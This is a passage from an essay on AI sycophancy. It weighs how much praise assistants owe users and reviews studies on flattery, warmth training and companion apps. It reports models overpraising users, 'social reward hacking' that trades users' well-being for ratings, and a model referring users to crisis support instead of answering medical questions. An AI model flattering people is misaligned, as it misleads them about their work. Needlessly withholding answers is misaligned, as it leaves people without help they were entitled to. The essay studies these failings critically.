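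| Does the reliance leave her free? | Less free, since she has nothing to work on and a reason to come back for more | Yes, but it does not help her | Yes, since she can revise the story and ask other readers |

The refusal is more honest than the praise but just as uninformative, because good and bad writers would get the same answer. The specific appraisal is the most useful response, provided the assistant can judge fiction. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged 1,300 stories and asked language models for feedback. The comments were specific and mostly accurate, but the models often missed the biggest fault and misjudged when to praise or criticise.

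Newer models may well do better. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to train models to give feedback on stories, in which only 2.8% of the feedback got the lowest of five quality scores. It also notes that the best suggestion depends on what the author is trying to do, and that the trained model reflects the consensus of the people who supplied its data. These limitations are a good reason to send the student to readers whose taste she knows.

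How much praise she deserves depends on the standard. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, score the quality of someone's contribution, V, and the quality they would expect from that person, E, both from 0 to 1. The praise that the contribution warrants is then:

W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers fit α, β₀ and β₁ to human judgements. Excess praise is the amount of praise above W. With invented constants (α = 1, β₀ = 0, β₁ = 4), a story worth 0.5 warrants praise of 0.69 if readers expected 0.3 from its author, but only 0.17 if they expected 0.9.

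Good teachers do something similar, but the formula also lets an assistant praise people lavishly by expecting little of them. A student praised for a beginner's story might think the story is good by any standard. "Good for a first attempt" is clearer than "great" and almost as kind.

Declining to rank her has some experimental support. In *The Effects of Social-Comparison Versus Mastery Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, Corpus, Ogle and Love-Geiger (2006) gave 86 children, aged about 11, some fairly easy puzzles. They told some children that they were better at the puzzles than most kids, told others that they were getting the hang of them, and gave the rest only a score. The children then did a drawing task without feedback. Afterward, those told they were mastering the puzzles showed more intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, while those told they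 were better than other children showed less.

Scientific American's *The Problem with Telling Children They’re Better Than Others* describes an experiment in which 583 children wrote about being better than their peers, about being better than they used to be, or about neither. Both comparisons made children proud, but those who compared themselves with peers wanted to be superior to them, while those who compared themselves with their past selves wanted to improve. Unlike the experiments on flattering chatbots, this one measured the desire to be superior to others. Adults may respond differently than children.

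### The case for restraint

Indiscriminate praise misleads people who do not know how indiscriminate it is. A defender of flattery can reply that users already allow for this, since those in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment apparently discounted an ordinary chatbot's agreement. But praise is harder to discount because its reliability varies by subject. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 12% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies overall, but in 0.3% of those about chemistry and 42% of those about moral reasoning (54% for GPT-5.4). A student who has learned from her chemistry homework that the assistant rarely overpraises may trust its praise too much on work without a right answer, such as a story she has written.

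It also seems wrong for a company to profit from a need that its own product enlarges. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, quote Replika's chief executive, who said of something that is always there and never criticises you, "how can you not fall in love with that?" They call the danger "social reward hacking", in which an AI system uses social cues to win short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it.

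But respectable businesses also enlarge the needs they serve. A piano teacher makes her pupils want more music, and nobody objects to that. Also, no one has shown that a chatbot's praise makes people want more praise. In the three-week study of advice, people turned to the flattering assistant more, but that might only mean that they liked it.

The missing evidence is a weakness in the argument, but the piano teacher is a poor comparison. Her pupils play better each year, so they become more able to satisfy the appetite she has given them. Someone who has got used to a chatbot telling him that everything he writes is brilliant doesn't write any better as a result, and he will have trouble finding anyone else who says so.

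The last argument for restraint is that people choose things in the moment that they do not endorse later. The student may want praise tonight, but after a magazine rejects the story in the spring, she may wish the assistant had mentioned the last page. However, her later judgment can also be wrong, since she may have forgotten that the praise got her through a bad week.

This is a strong reply to a company that guesses what its users will later think, but a weaker one if the user decides beforehand. If a user says on Sunday that she wants blunt comments on Wednesday's draft, an assistant that gives them is following her instructions, even if by Wednesday she would prefer compliments. But most people will never think to give such an instruction.

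### The case against restraint

Adults are entitled to choose comfort over accuracy. A man can buy himself a mug that calls him the world's best father, and few people think the shop should refuse to sell it. An assistant that withholds praise to benefit him is paternalistic, because it overrides his choice.

Whether withholding praise is paternalistic, as this objection claims, depends on why the assistant does it. A friend who won't call a bad poem good is refusing to lie, which deprives the poet of nothing he had a right to. But if she thought the poem was good and kept quiet to stop him becoming vain, she would be managing him. So an assistant is paternalistic if it rations true compliments, but not if it declines to give false praise.

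Honesty is no reason to refuse a request for praise when nobody would be deceived. A user might ask an assistant to play a football coach who thinks everything the user does is magnificent. The user knows he asked for this praise, so to justify refusing him, a company would need evidence that people come to believe the coach. Some probably do, since users can feel guilty towards companions they know are not human. For most adults, the coach is probably harmless fiction.

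People with no other source of esteem present a harder case. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls calls self-respect perhaps the most important of the primary goods, which are things such as liberty and income that people have reason to want whatever else they want. By self-respect he means a person's conviction that his plans are worth carrying out and his confidence that he can carry them out. Without it, Rawls thinks, nothing may seem worth doing. If a chatbot's praise gives someone this conviction and he can't get it elsewhere, withdrawing the praise for the sake of accuracy looks cruel.

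*With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) quotes John Tattersal, a Replika user who had lost most of his family and whose friends had moved on. He called his companion "a blessing in my life". The paper also discusses two defenders of such relationships. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker argues that sociable robots can bring many of the same health and happiness benefits as human company. The roboticist Kate Darling compares robots to pets, which people can love without being loved equally in return.

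Lott and Hasselberger reply that friends care about each other's good for its own sake. A chatbot, unlike a dog, cannot live well or badly, so it has no good of its own for anyone to care about. They conclude that the idea of a tool for fixing loneliness is misguided, and that such tools may weaken people's ability to make friends.

Another reply comes from Rawls's own account, in which self-respect depends partly on appreciation from people we esteem in turn and partly on activities that draw on our abilities. A just society owes its members the social bases of self-respect, such as equal liberties and associations in which others value what they do, but it can't give them the feeling directly. A chatbot that praises every user equally provides none of these bases.

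Lavish praise may also be worst for the people who seem to need it most. In *That’s not Just Beautiful—That’s Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues had 240 children copy a Van Gogh painting and gave some of them a note of praise, supposedly from a professional painter. When the note called their work "incredibly beautiful" rather than "beautiful", children with low self-esteem took on fewer difficult drawings afterwards, while children with high self-esteem took on more. In another of their studies, adults made what was apparently a well-meant mistake, inflating their praise 33% of the time for imaginary children with low self-esteem and 18% of the time for those with high self-esteem.

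Withholding validation from an isolated man does not give him a friend. He presumably already knows that human esteem is better, and the critics have no plan to provide it. An assistant can still comfort him without judging him, and the experiment with children suggests that plain praise for something he has really done, such as repairing a clock, might encourage him. Such comfort and praise are much less than Rawls had in mind, and someone too ill to do much would get little of the praise.

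A designer who decides how much praise people can safely have also resembles Emile's tutor, who secretly arranged the boy's world. Companies can remove the secrecy by publishing their policies and having the assistant explain, when someone asks, why it will not rank them, but they would still decide how much praise users get. Few users will read the policies, and someone who has only used candid assistants can't know whether she would prefer another kind. But a company that trains its model on users' clicks also influences their self-love, probably with less thought.

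Finally, a cold assistant can also do harm. In an example from Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, a man insists that the earth is flat and mentions that his peers have just humiliated him for it. An assistant that lectures him on physics and ignores the humiliation treats him badly, even though its facts are right. One can reply that the assistant should be kind to him and still tell him that the earth is round, but that reply works only if companies can build assistants that reliably do both.

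### Whether an assistant can be warm without flattering

OpenAI told Axios that it can train warmth and sycophancy independently. When the company made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it promised small touches such as "Good question" and reported no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI had not explained how praising what users write differs from sycophancy. The objection is fair, because "Good question" is informative only if the model doesn't say it about every question.

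Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that warmer models were less accurate and more sycophantic. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies more warmly while preserving their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o itself, and compared each with its original on questions with known answers. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task.

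| Questions | Rise in error rate after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| Average, adjusted for model and task | 7.4 |
| When the user also stated a false belief | 11 |
| When the user also expressed sadness | 11.9 |

The paper's abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worse cases, since the average is lower. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, to check whether retraining itself had caused the increase. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below.

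The warm style included validating language as well as friendliness and empathy, so the experiment shows what can happen when a company trains for warmth and validation together. It is weaker evidence about friendliness alone. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

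*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes that warmth was to blame. Shi and colleagues retrained small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using one version with warm replies and another with replies in their original tone. The original replies lowered scores about as much as the warm ones. A Llama model lost 9 percentage points on common falsehoods with either version, and a DeepSeek model lost 14 points on trivia with the original replies but only 5 with the warm ones. They think the models got worse mainly because the conversations were unlike the test questions.

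Both teams could be right. Small models may lose abilities more easily in retraining, and Shi and colleagues retrained only small ones, using nearly ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues. In their cold comparison, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three larger models without warmth, which did the models little harm. The rebuttal therefore casts serious doubt on the result for the small Llama model, but much less on the result for GPT-4o.

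Shi and colleagues' own data also suggest that constant warmth can make models less honest. In another experiment, they trained models on material closer to the tests, using either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to each subject. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the always-warm version was less honest in all three model families, scoring 27% against 42% for Llama, 22% against 51% for Qwen, and 55% against 62% for DeepSeek. It did at least as well as the other version on tests of common falsehoods and medical knowledge. In a preliminary experiment, rewarding a model directly for empathy weakened its factual recall and honesty.

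Pulipaka and colleagues provide better evidence about current assistants because they tested eight recent models and scored flattery and coldness separately. A simulated user pressured the model over five messages, and another language model judged the whole conversation. A model failed for coldness if it ignored or distorted what the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices. The table gives the failure rates for two models.

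| Instructions to the model | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and acknowledge what the user shares | 24.9% | At most 1.8% | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |

Instructions to put accuracy first reduced flattery in all eight models but also made them colder. The balanced instructions, tested on four models, cut flattery by roughly half or more without making the models colder. But the researchers wrote those instructions to do well on their own scoring rules, so they may work less well elsewhere. The researchers call the coldness a "paternalism trap". The name is confusing because the models hardly ever overrode anyone's choices; mostly they failed to acknowledge, or misrepresented, what people had told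 them.

OpenAI's claim is therefore roughly right about what is possible. An assistant can flatter less than it does now and stay warm, though removing the last of the flattery may make it somewhat less warm. But a company won't get this result just by training for friendliness. It has to measure both warmth and sycophancy, because a cold assistant would score well on a test that measures only sycophancy.

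### When the user changes too

A company cannot learn what its users want in the long run by measuring warmth and flattery. Developers usually treat a person's goals as fixed and use the person's feedback to check whether a model serves those goals. Kirk and colleagues argue that a long relationship with an AI can change both the goals and the feedback. They propose "socioaffective alignment", aligning AI systems with people's goals while accounting for how the system and the user influence each other.

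After a term of compliments, the student might ask for criticism less often and give compliments higher ratings. A company that relied on her ratings would conclude that it was serving her better.

Kirk and colleagues base their proposal on three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and connection with others. An assistant that rewrites a student's last page gives her what she wants now, but may leave her no better at writing endings. Designers could add small obstacles to getting help so that people keep using their own skills. Kirk and colleagues also want systems to help users recognise patterns in the relationship that they would not endorse if they knew about them.

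The proposal describes the problem better than it solves it, because, as it acknowledges, a legitimate change in someone's preferences is hard to tell from undue influence. A student who gives up thrillers for poetry after months of talking to an assistant may simply have discovered that she likes poetry. But the proposal suggests what to look for after a few months, such as whether the endings of her stories have improved and whether she still shows her stories to anyone else.

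### Settings, defaults and other people

Companies could leave the choice to users. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, wrote that the company wants ChatGPT to work "in the way that suits you best", as Axios reports. A single setting that ran from honest to supportive would be a mistake, because anyone who wanted kindness would have to accept flattery too. Separate settings for tone and for how much criticism the assistant volunteers would be better, provided neither affected accuracy. The student could then ask for gentle comments on one fault at a time and still get accurate ones.

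A user should ideally choose whether to get frank comments before she shares any work, since people who have just talked to a flattering assistant tend to prefer it. Some of those who most need frank comments will still turn them off, but letting adults choose is worth that drawback.

Firm defaults are easier to justify for children, partly because children took part in many of the experiments on praise. *The effects of praise on children's intrinsic motivation* (2002), a review, concluded that sincere praise is especially helpful when it credits things children can control, supports their autonomy, doesn't rely too heavily on comparison and sets standards they can reach. An assistant for minors could follow this advice with plain, specific praise that compares their work only with their own earlier work. Confident children might lose a little, since inflated praise encouraged them to take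 on harder drawings. Companies will sometimes mistake adults for children, but those adults lose very little by getting plain praise.

Companion apps need different defaults from general assistants because many of their users come for affection. A companion need not volunteer criticism of a user's poem. It can wait until the user asks, then give a truthful opinion gently. But it should be more careful than a general assistant to protect the user's freedom, for example by accepting a goodbye at once and never claiming to need the user. Companies should also test companions on the subjects people bring to them, because Pulipaka and colleagues found that both flattery and coldness were most common in conversations about family and friends.

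Any of these assistants could also direct people to other people, as the specific appraisal does when it suggests asking the teacher and two classmates, but this is easy to do badly. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, an ordinary Llama model sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering, and its accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. Someone frightened about a drug interaction needs to know about the drugs, so the assistant should answer the question before suggesting other support.

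A suggestion to contact someone is more likely to work if it names the person and something to ask them. If a user says he has nobody, the assistant could look for a local club or a telephone befriending service instead of telling him again to call a friend. If he isn't interested, it should drop the subject and keep talking to him.
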